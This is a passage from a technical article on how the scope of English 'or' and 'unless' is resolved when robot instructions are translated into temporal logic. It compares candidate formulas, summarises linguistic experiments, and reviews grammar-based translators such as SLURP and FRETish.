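- It depends on the inclusive reading, since F b ⊕ F d and F(b ⊕ d) have different meanings.
- In STL, both alternatives need the same time limit. "Reach B within 10 seconds or reach C within 15 seconds" has to keep its two F operators.
- Leaving out the brackets can still produce something else entirely. Under the convention in Katoen (2019), *Model Checking*, F and G bind more tightly than ∨, so F b ∨ d means (F b) ∨ d.

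Misplacing ∨ can also cancel a prohibition. One reading of "never visit the bookshelf or the desk" was G¬b ∨ G¬d, which permanently bans at least one of the places. Moving ∨ inside G gives G(¬b ∨ ¬d), which only forbids being at both places at the same time. If the robot can't be in two places at once, every possible trace satisfies that formula.

### "After every request, deliver to the bookshelf or the desk"

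A user who gives this instruction may want the robot to pick one place and stick to it, or may be happy for it to choose afresh each time. Let *r* mean that a request arrives, and let *b* and *d* now mean that the robot makes a delivery to the bookshelf or to the desk. The obvious translations are:

- **One choice for good:** G(r → F b) ∨ G(r → F d)
- **A fresh choice each time:** G(r → F(b ∨ d))

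The fixed-choice and fresh-choice formulas are equivalent, even though G does not distribute over ∨. The fixed-choice formula implies the fresh-choice one. For the converse, suppose both halves of the fixed-choice formula are false. Then some request has no delivery to the bookshelf after it, and some request has no delivery to the desk after it. No delivery to either place follows the later of these two requests, so the fresh-choice formula is also false.

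The trace {r} {d} {r} {b} helps explain this. G(r → F b) is true of the trace, even though the robot seems to make a new choice each time, answering the first request at the desk and the second at the bookshelf. The bookshelf delivery comes after both requests, and F has no deadline, so one delivery can answer any number of earlier requests. If a request arrives at every step, we get the special case that G(F φ ∨ F ψ) is equivalent to GF φ ∨ GF ψ, which Kfoury lists among equivalences that may surprise people.

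To separate the readings, each request needs an answer of its own. If the robot has to deliver at the very next step, the formulas are

G(r → X b) ∨ G(r → X d) and G(r → X(b ∨ d)).

A less demanding version requires a delivery before the next request:

G(r → X(¬r U b)) ∨ G(r → X(¬r U d)) and G(r → X(¬r U (b ∨ d))).

In both pairs the fresh-choice formula allows more traces. For example, {r} {d} {r} {b} satisfies it but not the other formula, because the request at position 0 gets a delivery to the desk and the one at position 2 gets a delivery to the bookshelf, so neither place gets a delivery for both requests. A time limit such as F[0,60] also works if the requests are far enough apart. If they arrive ten seconds apart, one delivery may still count for both.

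Even these fixed-choice formulas allow extra deliveries to the other place. A user who wants the robot never to use the other place at all needs

G(r → F(b ∨ d)) ∧ (G¬b ∨ G¬d),

which {r} {d} {r} {b} also violates.

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, illustrate this familiar ambiguity with "Every agent can prevent a breach", which may mean that each agent can prevent some breach or that there is one breach that every agent can prevent. In the robot's instruction, "every request" corresponds to "every agent", and "the bookshelf or the desk" to "a breach". Their dataset pairs sentences with formulas in a logic of what groups of agents can bring about. When such a sentence has two admissible readings, the dataset stores both formulas, and a translation counts as correct only if it produces both. This policy seems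 sensible, but as the example with F shows, two formulas that seem to express different readings may mean the same thing.

### "Go to the bookshelf or the desk, then the couch"

The couch may be the last stop in either case, or it may belong only to the trip to the desk:

- **Couch in either case:** F((b ∨ d) ∧ F c)
- **Couch only after the desk:** F b ∨ F(d ∧ F c)

The formula that requires the couch in either case, F((b ∨ d) ∧ F c), is equivalent to F(b ∧ F c) ∨ F(d ∧ F c), because ∧ and F both distribute over ∨. Any trace that satisfies F(b ∧ F c) also satisfies F b, so F((b ∨ d) ∧ F c) implies F b ∨ F(d ∧ F c). The converse fails on the trace ∅ {b} ∅, where the robot goes to the bookshelf but never reaches the couch.

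The ambiguity remains when the choice comes at the end of the sentence. "Go to the couch, then the bookshelf or the desk" most naturally means F(c ∧ F(b ∨ d)), but it could also mean F(c ∧ F b) ∨ F d, where going to the desk is an alternative to going to the couch and then the bookshelf. The trace ∅ {d} satisfies only the second formula.

Distribution doesn't help with either sentence. Under the law for F, "eventually" can apply to the choice as a whole or to each alternative separately, but the law doesn't determine whether a further requirement, like the visit to the couch, belongs to both alternatives or just one.

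### "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A"

Fushimi and colleagues use this sentence as their main example. With A, B and C standing for the robot being in each region, they give two formulas:

- **Avoidance covers only C:** F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- **Avoidance covers everything:** F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

The formula in which avoidance covers everything can be expanded to

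(F[0,10] B ∧ G[0,10] ¬A) ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A).

Dropping the avoidance condition from the left half gives a formula in which avoidance covers only C. This formula allows every run that is allowed when avoidance covers both B and C, and it also allows others. For example, a robot that crosses A after three seconds and reaches B after seven has the trace ∅ {A} ∅ {B}, which satisfies the C-only formula but violates the formula in which avoidance covers both.

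The C-only formula is also weaker than it looks, because with an inclusive "or" the condition on C applies only if the robot doesn't reach B in time. If the robot crosses A on its way to C and then goes on to B, all within ten seconds, it breaks the condition on C, but the visit to B still makes the whole formula true.

The word "while" also leaves open when the avoidance ends. In both formulas the robot must stay out of A for the full ten seconds, even if it reaches C after four. Someone who cares only about the route might prefer ¬A U[0,10] C, which lifts the restriction once the robot reaches C. If the robot must avoid A on the way to either B or C, the formula becomes ¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C). Because U distributes over ∨ on its right, this formula still implies F[0,10] B ∨ (¬A U[0,10] C), so the reading that applies avoidance to both destinations is still the stronger one.

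Which reading is wider depends on what the modifier does. "Then the couch" and "while avoiding A" both add a requirement, so attaching either to fewer alternatives makes the formula wider. An "if" has the opposite effect. In "Go to the bookshelf or the desk if the reading room is open", let *o* mean that the room is open at the start. If the condition covers both places, the formula is o → (F b ∨ F d). If it covers only the desk, the user presumably means that the desk is an acceptable choice when the room is open, which gives F b ∨ (o ∧ F d). The second formula is narrower. A robot that stays put when the room is closed satisfies the first, because *o* is false, but violates the second.

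A translator that turns every "if" into an arrow would render the desk-only reading as F b ∨ (o → F d), which is equivalent to o → (F b ∨ F d). The translation then no longer distinguishes the two readings, and the robot may stay at home when the room is closed, whichever reading the user meant.

Longer sentences combine these choices. Fushimi and colleagues tested an instruction for the robot to reach B and then reach C or reach D while avoiding A, with time limits of 10 seconds for B, 15 for C and 5 for D. They identified five readings of it.

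| Reaching D is an alternative to | Avoidance covers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| reaching C | D only | F[0,10](B ∧ (F[0,15] C ∨ (F[0,5] D ∧ G[0,5] ¬A))) |
| reaching C | C or D | F[0,10](B ∧ (F[0,15] C ∨ F[0,5] D) ∧ G[0,15] ¬A) |
| reaching C | the whole task | F[0,10](B ∧ (F[0,15] C ∨ F[0,5] D)) ∧ G[0,25] ¬A |
| reaching B and then C | D only | F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C) ∨ (F[0,5] D ∧ G[0,5] ¬A) |
| reaching B and then C | the whole task | (F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C) ∨ F[0,5] D) ∧ G[0,25] ¬A |

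Three of the formulas treat D as an alternative to C, and two treat it as an alternative to the whole sequence. Within each group, requiring the robot to avoid A over more of the task makes the formula stricter. But no formula from one group implies any formula from the other. A robot that never enters A, reaches B after eight seconds and reaches D after twelve satisfies all three formulas in the first group and neither in the second. If it instead goes straight to D in three seconds and never visits B, it satisfies both formulas in the second group and none in the first. Because no single reading is stricter than all the others, a cautious translator can't default to the strictest one.

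### How readers attach a trailing modifier

Linguists call it high attachment when a modifier applies to everything that "and" or "or" joins, and low attachment when it applies only to the nearest part. *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2010) gives the example "It might be rejected or flagged for further processing". With high attachment, a rejected item also goes on to further processing.

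Yang and colleagues used 138 phrases from requirements documents, which 17 computing professionals had labelled as high attachment, low attachment or ambiguous. For "security and privacy requirements", 12 chose high attachment, one chose low and four called it ambiguous. For "electrical characteristics and interface", four chose high, four chose low and nine called it ambiguous. Yang and colleagues call an ambiguity nocuous, or harmful, if neither reading was chosen by more than a set share of the judges. The larger share was 12/17 (71%) for the security phrase and 4/17 (24%) for the electrical one. They say the threshold should depend on how serious a misunderstanding would be, and contrast safety-critical systems with cookbooks. About 86% of the phrases were noun compounds, so the figures are weaker evidence about instructions such as "reach B or reach C while avoiding A".

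Yang and colleagues also list clues to the preferred reading. High attachment is more likely if the joined words are similar in meaning, share a suffix or often appear together. Low attachment is more likely if the modifier often appears with the nearest word and rarely with the other. By these clues, high attachment should be the preferred reading of "reach B or reach C", because its two halves are nearly identical.

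Readers also tend to attach new material to the phrase they have just read, which favors the opposite interpretation. Joseph and Liversedge (2013), in *Children's and Adults' On-Line Processing of Syntactically Ambiguous Sentences during Reading*, tracked eye movements over sentences like "I think I'll wear the new skirt I bought tomorrow", in which "tomorrow" must modify "wear" rather than the closer verb "bought". Children and adults had similar preferences, but children were slower to notice when they had misread a sentence. These sentences contain no "or", and the evidence as a whole doesn't settle how most people would understand the instruction about A, B and C.

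Adding "either" also helps readers. *Processing Coordinate Structures in Chinese* describes an experiment by Frazier and Clifton in which the word made the end of sentences such as "Sam either wants his mother or his father" easier to process. Staub and Clifton later compared sentences like "John borrowed a rake or his wife bought one" with versions that began with "Either". According to *Syntactic prediction during self‐paced reading is age invariant*, they argued that "either" lets readers build the structure for "or" in advance. Without it, readers assume the first noun phrase is the verb's only object and must revise this when they reach "or".

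"Either" gives some indication of where a choice begins, but what "while avoiding A" applies to depends on where the choice ends, so "Either reach B or reach C while avoiding A" is as ambiguous as before. It marks even the beginning only roughly. In the sentence about Sam, "either" comes before "wants", though "or" joins only the two parents. "Either" is more useful with "always". "Either always stay at the bookshelf or always stay at the desk" clearly means G b ∨ G d, though mostly because "always" is repeated. A drawback of "either" is that it makes more people take "or" to mean "not both".

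In writing, a comma can suggest low attachment, as in "Reach B, or reach C while avoiding A", or high attachment, as in "Reach B or reach C, while avoiding A". The one piece of experimental evidence here is indirect and not encouraging. *Language influences music harmony perception* used Dutch sentences like "The surgeon consoled the man and the woman put her hand on his forehead", in which readers may at first think that the surgeon consoled both people. A comma before "and" rules this out, but in a pre-test people did not find the sentences with the comma significantly easier. The pre-test measured difficulty rather than interpretation, so a comma may still affect which meaning people choose.

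Changing the word order is more dependable. "While avoiding A, reach B or reach C" puts the condition before both alternatives, just as "Within 10 seconds" covers both in each of Fushimi and colleagues' formulas. If the condition should apply only to C, the speaker can say "Reach C while avoiding A, or reach B". Using the verb only once may also help. Fushimi and colleagues identify a single reading of "Reach B or C within 10 seconds", presumably because there is only one "reach" for the time limit to modify.

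## "Unless" as a hidden "or"

A sentence can express a disjunction without the word "or". Logic textbooks translate "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P", or ¬Q → P. Nadathur and Lassiter trace this definition to Reichenbach (1947) and Quine (1959) in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*. The formula ¬Q → P is false only when P and Q are both false, so it is equivalent to P ∨ Q. Under this translation, "The robot is in the hall unless the alarm is sounding" is true if the robot is in the hall, the alarm is sounding, or both.

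This works for a single moment, but "Stay in the hall unless the alarm sounds" covers a stretch of time. P ∨ Q leaves open whether the robot has to come back when the alarm stops, and whether the instruction requires the alarm to sound at some point. A one-off task such as "Deliver the parcel unless the customer cancels" becomes F p ∨ F k, where *p* means that the robot delivers the parcel and *k* that the customer cancels. A robot that does nothing for a week, until the customer gives up and cancels, satisfies this formula.

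### Five formulas for "a unless b"

Let *a* mean that the robot is in the hall and *b* that the alarm is sounding.

- **a U b:** the robot stays until the alarm sounds, and the alarm must sound.
- **a W b**, defined as (a U b) ∨ G a: the robot stays until the alarm sounds, or for ever if it never does.
- **G(a ∨ b):** the robot may be out of the hall only while the alarm is sounding.
- **G(a ↔ ¬b):** the robot is in the hall exactly when the alarm is silent.
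- **G((a ∧ ¬b) → X(a ∨ b)):** if the robot is in the hall and the alarm is silent, then at the next step the robot is still there or the alarm is sounding. This is the "unless" of UNITY, a notation and logic for distributed programs that Chandy and Misra introduced in 1988.

In the table, the last set of each trace repeats for ever.

| Trace | a U b | a W b | G(a ∨ b) | G(a ↔ ¬b) | UNITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
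| {a} (no alarm, robot stays) | false | true | true | true | true |
| {a} {b} ∅ (leaves at the alarm, never returns) | true | true | false | false | true |
| {a} {a, b} {a} (ignores the alarm) | true | true | true | false | true |
| {a} {b} {a} ∅ (returns, then wanders off) | true | true | false | false | false |
| ∅ (never in the hall) | false | false | false | false | true |

By definition, a U b implies a W b. G(a ↔ ¬b) implies G(a ∨ b), because if exactly one of *a* and *b* holds at each step, at least one does. G(a ∨ b) implies a W b. If the alarm never sounds, *a* must hold at every step, which gives G a. If it does sound, *a* must hold at every step before the first alarm, which gives a U b. G(a ∨ b) also implies the UNITY formula, because a ∨ b then holds at every next step.

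None of these implications holds in reverse. The trace {a} satisfies a W b but not a U b, and {a} {a, b} {a} satisfies G(a ∨ b) but not G(a ↔ ¬b). The trace {a} {b} ∅ satisfies both a W b and the UNITY formula but violates G(a ∨ b).

In the other pairs, neither formula implies the other. The last two rows of the table show this for a W b and the UNITY formula, and the first two rows show it for a U b and G(a ∨ b).

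The formulas with W, with G(a ∨ b) and from UNITY are more closely related than they look, because all three can be written with W:

- a W b applies once, from the start of the trace.
- G(a W b) applies afresh at every step, and is equivalent to G(a ∨ b).
- G(a → (a W b)) applies whenever the robot is in the hall, and is equivalent to the UNITY formula.

For the equivalence with G(a ∨ b), a W b can be true at a step only if *a* or *b* is true there. Conversely, if a ∨ b holds at every step, it holds from each step onward, so a W b is true at each step by the argument above. For the UNITY formula, suppose the robot is in the hall and the alarm is silent. The formula requires the robot to stay there from one step to the next until the alarm sounds, so a W b holds. Conversely, if a W b holds at a step where the robot is in the hall and the alarm is silent, *a* or *b* must hold at the next step.

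Adding "always" to the sentence can change its meaning. "Always stay in the hall unless the alarm sounds" suggests G(a W b), which requires the robot to return when the alarm stops, while a W b lets it stay away permanently once the alarm has sounded.

### Equivalent ways to write weak until

The sentence from nl2spec in the first section had two candidate translations, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a). To show that they are equivalent, suppose first that (a U b) ∨ G a is true. If a U b is true, b ∨ G a is true at the first step where *b* holds, and *a* holds at every step before it. If G a is true, b ∨ G a is true at position 0. Either way, a U (b ∨ G a) is true.

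Suppose a U (b ∨ G a) is true. Then *b* or G a holds at some step *j*, and *a* is true at every earlier step. If *b* holds at *j*, a U b is true. If G a holds at *j*, then *a* is true before *j* and from *j* onward, so G a is true of the whole trace.

The formula a W b is also equivalent to ¬(¬b U (¬a ∧ ¬b)), so it is violated exactly when the robot is out of the hall before the alarm has sounded. Such a violation always occurs after finitely many steps. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, define a safety property as one that a trace has exactly when all its finite prefixes pass some test. For a W b, the test is that the robot has not been out of the hall before the first alarm. No such test works for a U b. Every finite prefix of {a} {a} {a} … could still continue with an alarm, so every prefix would have to pass, yet the whole trace violates the formula.

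While a run is in progress, a monitor for either formula outputs "true" at the first alarm, "false" if the robot leaves before it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A planner treats the two formulas differently because a U b makes the alarm part of the goal. If the robot can reach the alarm button from the hall, pressing it is a good plan. If the robot can't guarantee an alarm, the planner may report that it can't guarantee success, even though the task only required the robot to stay where it was.

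### How the operator got its name

Manna and Pnueli (1983), in *Proving Precedence Properties*, call the weak until "the unless operator" and define it as "always p, or p until q". They wanted to prove that concurrent programs do things in the right order, for instance that a program never grants a resource to a process that hasn't asked for it. In earlier work they had expressed such properties with the ordinary until.

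They had two reasons to prefer "unless". First, it can express the ordinary until, since a U b is equivalent to (a W b) ∧ F b. They compared this to splitting the claim that a program finishes with the right answer into the claims that any answer it gives is right and that it finishes. Second, "unless" makes proofs easier. A program can satisfy "G a or a U b" on every run without satisfying G a on every run or a U b on every run, because the alarm sounds on some runs and not on others. For such a program, a W b can't be proved by proving one of its alternatives for all runs.

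Manna and Pnueli also give a rule for collapsing nested operators: p W (q W r) implies (p ∨ q) W r. The nested formula puts a period of *p* before a period of *q*, while the collapsed formula allows them in any order. The trace {q} {p} {r} satisfies only the collapsed formula.

UNITY uses the same word for a rule about single steps. *Formal Methods and Event Notification Systems in Mobile Computing Environment* (2019) describes the notation "p co q", meaning that any state satisfying *p* is followed by one satisfying *q*. UNITY's "a unless b" is then (a ∧ ¬b) co (a ∨ b). It is typically used to state that a counter *u* never decreases, by writing "u = k unless u > k" for every number *k*. The counter cannot start at every *k*, which is why the UNITY formula, unlike a W b, is true of a robot that is never in the hall. Similarly, "a unless false" in UNITY means that *a*, once true, stays true,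 but with Manna and Pnueli's operator it means that *a* is always true.

### "Do not enter the lab unless the light is green"

If *lab* means "the robot is in the lab" and *green* means "the light is green", the weak-until translation is ¬lab W green. This formula stops restricting the robot the first time the light is green. If the light is green for one second on Monday, the robot may enter the lab on Friday while the light is red.

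G(lab → green) requires the light to be green at every moment the robot is inside. It is equivalent to G(¬lab ∨ green), which has the form G(a ∨ b) with ¬lab as *a* and green as *b*, so it implies ¬lab W green. The weak-until formula also allows traces that G(lab → green) rules out, such as {green} {lab}, where the light is green before the robot enters but not while it is inside.

A user may also mean that the light has to be green at the moment of entering, but not afterward:

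G((¬lab ∧ X lab) → X green).

If the robot starts outside, this formula lies between the other two.

| Trace | ¬lab W green | Green on entry | G(lab → green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ {green} ∅ {lab} (enters after the light has changed back) | true | false | false |
| ∅ {lab, green} {lab} (light changes while inside) | true | true | false |
| ∅ {lab, green} ∅ (leaves in time) | true | true | true |
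| ∅ ∅ ∅ (stays outside) | true | true | true |

For safety, ¬lab W green is almost certainly wrong. The choice between the other two formulas depends on what the light is for. If green means that a laser is off, the user needs G(lab → green). The robot violates this formula as soon as the light turns red while it is in the lab, even if it is already heading for the door, so it can guarantee the formula only if it can predict when the light will change. If green means that the room has space for one more visitor, the robot only needs to check the light when it enters.

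Under the strong version, ¬lab U green, a robot that stays outside fails if the light never turns green. Liu and colleagues use this pattern safely for "Go to A, but only after visiting B", which they translate as F A ∧ (¬A U B). F A already requires the robot to reach A, and it can't do so before B, so replacing U with W would make no difference. A prohibition by itself doesn't include a requirement like F A, so the choice between U and W changes its meaning.

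### Does "P unless Q" say that P fails if Q holds?

G(a ↔ ¬b) requires the robot to leave the hall when the alarm sounds, and some users may well expect that. The corresponding formula for the lab, G(lab ↔ green), requires the robot to enter the lab every time the light turns green. Hardly anyone would understand the rule that way, so the biconditional can't be right for every "unless", but linguists have disagreed about whether it is right for some.

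Geis argued in 1973 that "unless" is closer to "except if" than to "if not". He observed that two "unless" clauses sound wrong when joined by "and", as in "I will leave unless Bill calls soon and unless Mary asks me to stay", but that the same sentence with "if … not" is fine. Geis's explanation is that an "unless" clause names the only exception, so two of them contradict each other. Von Fintel takes up this observation in *Exceptive Conditionals* (1991). He notes that joining the clauses with "or" seems acceptable, and says he isn't sure how this fits his account.

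The problem with "and" carries over to lists of rules. Suppose one line tells the robot to stay in the hall unless the alarm sounds, and another tells it to stay there unless a visitor rings (*v*). Translating each line separately gives

G(a ∨ b) ∧ G(a ∨ v), which is equivalent to G(a ∨ (b ∧ v)).

The robot may then leave only while the alarm is sounding and a visitor is ringing. The user probably meant G(a ∨ b ∨ v), which lets the robot leave while either is happening.

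Higginbotham raised a different difficulty in 1986. If "unless" means "or", then "No one will succeed unless he works hard" means that nobody succeeds and nobody works hard. A translator can make the same mistake with "Never enter the lab unless the light is green" by negating all of lab ∨ green instead of only *lab*. The result, G¬(lab ∨ green), forbids the light from ever being green.

Von Fintel compares "unless" to "but" in "Every student but John attended". On his account, "I will leave unless Bill calls" means that I leave in all relevant circumstances except those in which Bill calls. His uniqueness condition adds that those circumstances are the smallest set of exceptions that makes the claim true. It follows that I don't leave if Bill calls, so "unless" is biconditional. Leslie later changed the condition so that "unless" is biconditional with "every" but not with "no", since "No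 student will succeed unless he works hard" doesn't mean that every student who works hard will succeed.

Nadathur and Lassiter tested both accounts in *Unless*. They recruited 160 people online and analysed the answers of 155. Participants saw 20 red and blue marbles and judged sentences such as "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" true or false. The researchers varied the quantifier ("every" or "no"), the connective ("unless" or "if not"), and the share of marbles of the named colour that had dots, which made 24 conditions with about 105 answers each. All marbles of the other colour had dots in the "every" displays and none did in the "no" displays, so the "if not" sentence was always literally true. The table gives the percentage who answered "true", taking blue as the named colour.

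| Blue marbles with dots | Every … unless | Every … if not | No … unless | No … if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.9 | 96.8 | 5.5 | 60.0 |
| 20% | 41.3 | 67.0 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| 40% | 46.6 | 78.5 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| 60% | 49.1 | 75.5 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| all | 14.7 | 66.7 | 96.4 | 92.6 |

If "unless" were biconditional, "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" would be false whenever a blue marble had a dot. Participants accepted the sentence 41% to 66% of the time when some blue marbles had dots, but accepted clearly false control sentences only 2.4% of the time. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that "P fails if Q" is an implicature of "P unless Q", like the inference from "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn" to "and not otherwise". Speakers can cancel it, for example by saying that the answer is no unless you ask, and might be no even then.

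The results don't support a plain "if not" either. When every marble had a dot, 66.7% accepted the "if not" sentence, but only 14.7% accepted the "unless" sentence. Nadathur and Lassiter think that "unless" presupposes that the exception makes a difference, so people reject it when the main claim holds in every case. They leave open why "unless" does worse than "if not" in the middle rows with "every" but not with "no". Oddly, acceptance also rose from 41% to 66% as more blue marbles got dots, although each added dot took the display further from the biconditional.

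These were descriptions rather than commands, and the difference matters in at least one row. Only 5.5% accepted "No marble has a dot unless it is blue" when no marble had a dot, but a robot that never enters the lab has surely obeyed the rule about the light. In a command, the exception should change what the robot is allowed to do, even if the robot never uses it. A program can test for this in the same way as for free choice. If another rule bans the lab completely, the specification is consistent but the "unless" has no effect, and the program should probably tell the user.

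If "Stay in the hall unless the alarm sounds" is a standing instruction, G(a ∨ b) is a reasonable default. It allows the robot to leave during an alarm but doesn't require it to. A user who wants the robot to leave should add "and leave if it does", because the experiment suggests that many listeners would not take "unless" to require leaving.

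## How grammar-based parsers settle "or"

Before language models took over much of this work, programs that translated instructions into formulas usually combined a lexicon, which lists a meaning for each word, with a grammar, which determines how the meanings of neighbouring words combine. *Synthesis of LTL Formulas from Natural Language Texts* (Brunello, Montanari and Reynolds, 2019) considers translating LTL into English relatively easy, since a program can parse the formula and apply some heuristics to make the English sound natural. Ambiguity is the first obstacle it lists to translating English into LTL. In a grammar-based parser, the lexicon and the grammar each deal with a different part of the ambiguity of "or".

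### A lexical entry for "or"

The method of Fushimi and colleagues has a lexicon small enough to work through by hand. It uses lambda calculus notation, in which λx.f(x) is the function that takes *x* and returns f(x).

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| reach X | λI.F(I, X) |
| avoid X | λI.G(I, ¬X) |
| or | λQ.λP.(P ∨ Q) |
| while | λQ.λP.(P ∧ Q) |
| and then | λQ.λP.SEQ(P, Q) |
| within T seconds | λP.P(I(0, T)) |

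"Reach B" is a function that still needs a time interval *I*. "Or" takes the phrase on its right, Q, then the phrase on its left, P, and returns P ∨ Q. In "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", one way to combine the entries is:

1. "While" joins "reach C" and "avoiding A", which gives F(I, C) ∧ G(I, ¬A).
2. "Or" joins "reach B" to the result, which gives F(I, B) ∨ (F(I, C) ∧ G(I, ¬A)).
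3. "Within 10 seconds" sets every *I* to [0,10].

If "or" combines before "while", the result is (F(I, B) ∨ F(I, C)) ∧ G(I, ¬A), and the robot has to avoid A whether it goes to B or C. Both derivations use the same lexical entries and differ only in the order of combination. The grammar therefore handles scope, and a parser produces both readings if it finds both orders.

Whoever wrote the parser's entry for "or" made the word inclusive in every sentence, because the entry contains ∨ and no order of combination turns ∨ into ⊕. A user can still get the exclusive reading by spelling it out, as in "reach B while avoiding C or reach C while avoiding B", but only if the parser brackets that sentence correctly.

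A second entry for exclusive "or", λQ.λP.(P ⊕ Q), would make the meaning depend on the wording. In "reach B or reach C", it joins two tasks and gives F(I, B) ⊕ F(I, C), which limits the robot to one of the places. In "reach B or C", it joins two places before "reach" applies and gives F(I, B ⊕ C), which allows the robot to visit both. With ∨, the two wordings are equivalent. The new entry also joins only two phrases at a time, so it turns "reach B or reach C or reach D" into a chain of ⊕, which doesn't mean "exactly one". To get that meaning, the grammar would have to collect all the alternatives before excluding any pair of them.

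The grammar handles "or" better in prohibitions. Substituting B ∨ C for X in the entry for "avoid" gives G(I, ¬(B ∨ C)), so "avoid B or C" bans both places, as most English speakers would expect. "Avoid B or avoid C" gives G(I, ¬B) ∨ G(I, ¬C), which requires avoiding only one. The grammar follows the wording closely, perhaps too closely for a user who thinks the two sentences mean the same thing.

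### Restricted English

One way to prevent unwanted readings is to restrict what people can write, which leaves disambiguation to the user. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas took this approach in their structured English for robot controllers, which became an input language of LTLMoP, a Python toolkit for designing, testing and running such controllers. In *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, Lignos, Raman and colleagues report that the structured English grammar covers conditionals, goals, safety sentences and prepositions such as "between" and "near". They credit it with avoiding the ambiguity of ordinary English, but add that users still need to understand many details of the logic to write a working specification.

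TuLiP's *Specifications*, the documentation of a toolbox that also builds controllers from temporal logic, describes an even thinner layer of English. An option, off by default, lets users write "or" for ∨, "until" for U and "unless" for W. "In_hall unless alarm" then means a W b, where a stands for "in_hall" and b for "alarm". Adding "always" makes the bracketing matter again, because the result could be G(a W b) or (G a) W b. The first requires the robot to return to the hall when the alarm stops. The second is equivalent to b ∨ G a, which requires the robot to stay in the hall for ever, even if the alarm sounds later, unless it is already sounding at the start.

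Adding "unless" to a lexicon like the one above raises the same difficulty. The phrase "stay in the hall" already means G a when "unless" combines with it. Joining it to "the alarm sounds" with W gives the strange formula b ∨ G a. Joining it with ∨ gives G a ∨ F b, which lets the robot leave at once as long as the alarm sounds eventually. To produce a W b or G(a ∨ b), the entry for "unless" has to operate on *a* itself, inside the G. "Or" doesn't require this, which may be partly why parsers support it more often than "unless".

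Requirement patterns restrict the writer further. In the late 1990s Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected formulas that engineers often needed and named each one. For example, "S precedes P" stands for ¬P W S, the weak-until translation of "do not enter the lab unless the light is green". Konrad and Cheng later added real-time patterns and a structured English in which the writer picks a sentence frame, such as "if P holds, then S eventually holds", and fills in P and S.

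A frame of this kind settles the scope of "or" by allowing it only inside a slot. If the slots take plain conditions on a single state, "always" with "the sample is in the fridge or the freezer" in its slot can only mean G(fridge ∨ freezer), which lets the sample thaw as it moves back and forth. Expressing G fridge ∨ G freezer would need an "or" between two whole requirements. Writing the requirements on separate lines doesn't help, because a specification requires every line to be true.

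NASA's requirements tool FRET builds on such patterns. Its language, FRETish, divides a requirement into fields, including a condition, a timing and a response. Another field, "scope", specifies the stretch of time in which the requirement applies, not the part of a sentence that a word applies to. The timings include "always", "never", "eventually", "until" and "within". Each combination of options has a template that supplies the temporal operators, so the writer never decides where to put F or G.

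Inside a FRETish field, however, the writer supplies the logic and the brackets. One of NASA's examples of an unambiguous requirement is "FSM shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup". If "and" is replaced with "or", the meaning depends on where the brackets go. G((limits ∨ autopilot) → pullup) requires a pull-up whenever either condition holds. G(limits ∨ (autopilot → pullup)) requires one only when the autopilot is on and *limits* is false. FRETish is unambiguous here, as LTL is, because the writer has already chosen between these readings.

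Putting "unless" in the condition field can give a requirement an unintended meaning. NASA (2022) lists "unless" with "upon", "if", "when" and "where" as words that can introduce a condition. A condition is a trigger that fires when it becomes true, or at the start of the time interval if it is already true. Suppose "unless alarm" means the condition "not alarm", and a writer combines it with "the robot shall always satisfy in_hall". If the alarm is silent at the start, the trigger fires immediately, and "always" keeps the robot in the hall from then on, even during an alarm. A writer who wants G(a ∨ b) is better off putting the whole disjunction in the response, as in "the robot shall always satisfy in_hall or alarm". NASA's autopilot example also puts its "if" in the response: "the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude".

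### Ordinary English, one parse

Most people who give orders to a robot will not learn FRETish. Dzifcak and colleagues (2009) used a parser based on combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which each word has a category that determines what it can combine with. A predefined mapping linked words and phrases to formulas in two other logics, one about branching futures and one about the effects of actions. Lignos and colleagues point out that when a sentence falls outside a system's formal grammar, the user learns only that parsing failed. This is not so bad for "or", since a robot that rejects a sentence at least doesn't act on a misreading.

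Lignos and colleagues built their own system, SLURP, from general-purpose components. A tagger labels the parts of speech, a statistical parser finds the sentence's structure, and a further step restores the missing subject of a command ("*you* go to the hallway"). SLURP then looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database of verbs and their arguments, and picks the matching pattern that accounts for the most arguments. Finally, small programs called macros write the LTL. The researchers describe the process as deterministic and predictable, so each sentence produces at most one formula.

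The macro for "go to the bookshelf" doesn't produce F b, because the planner accepts goals only in the form GF φ. Instead, it introduces a memory proposition *m_b*, which is false at the start, and adds

G(X m_b ↔ (m_b ∨ X b)) ∧ GF m_b.

The robot has a memory of the bookshelf at the next step exactly when it has one already or is at the bookshelf at that step. Once true, the memory stays true, so GF m_b requires just one visit. (A visit at step 0 doesn't count, so a robot that starts at the bookshelf and leaves at once has to come back. F b would have been true from the start.)

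Lignos and colleagues illustrate lists only with "and", as in "Go to the hallway and lounge", and give no rule for "or" or "unless". Their macros could express either reading of "or". GF(m_b ∨ m_d) requires a visit to at least one of the places. GF(m_b ⊕ m_d) requires a visit to exactly one, because after visits to both, both memories stay true and m_b ⊕ m_d stays false. F(b ⊕ d), which also has ⊕ inside a temporal operator but uses no memories, does not rule out a later visit to the other place.

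The macros don't determine whether a list requires every copy of a command or just one. A simple rule would copy the command for each place and require all the copies. This is correct for "Go to the hallway and lounge", but it would send the robot to both rooms for "Go to the hallway or lounge". The rule would also be correct for "Don't go to the hallway or lounge", because SLURP turns a negative command into a G¬ condition, and requiring both conditions bans both rooms. A developer who tested only the prohibition would therefore miss the error.

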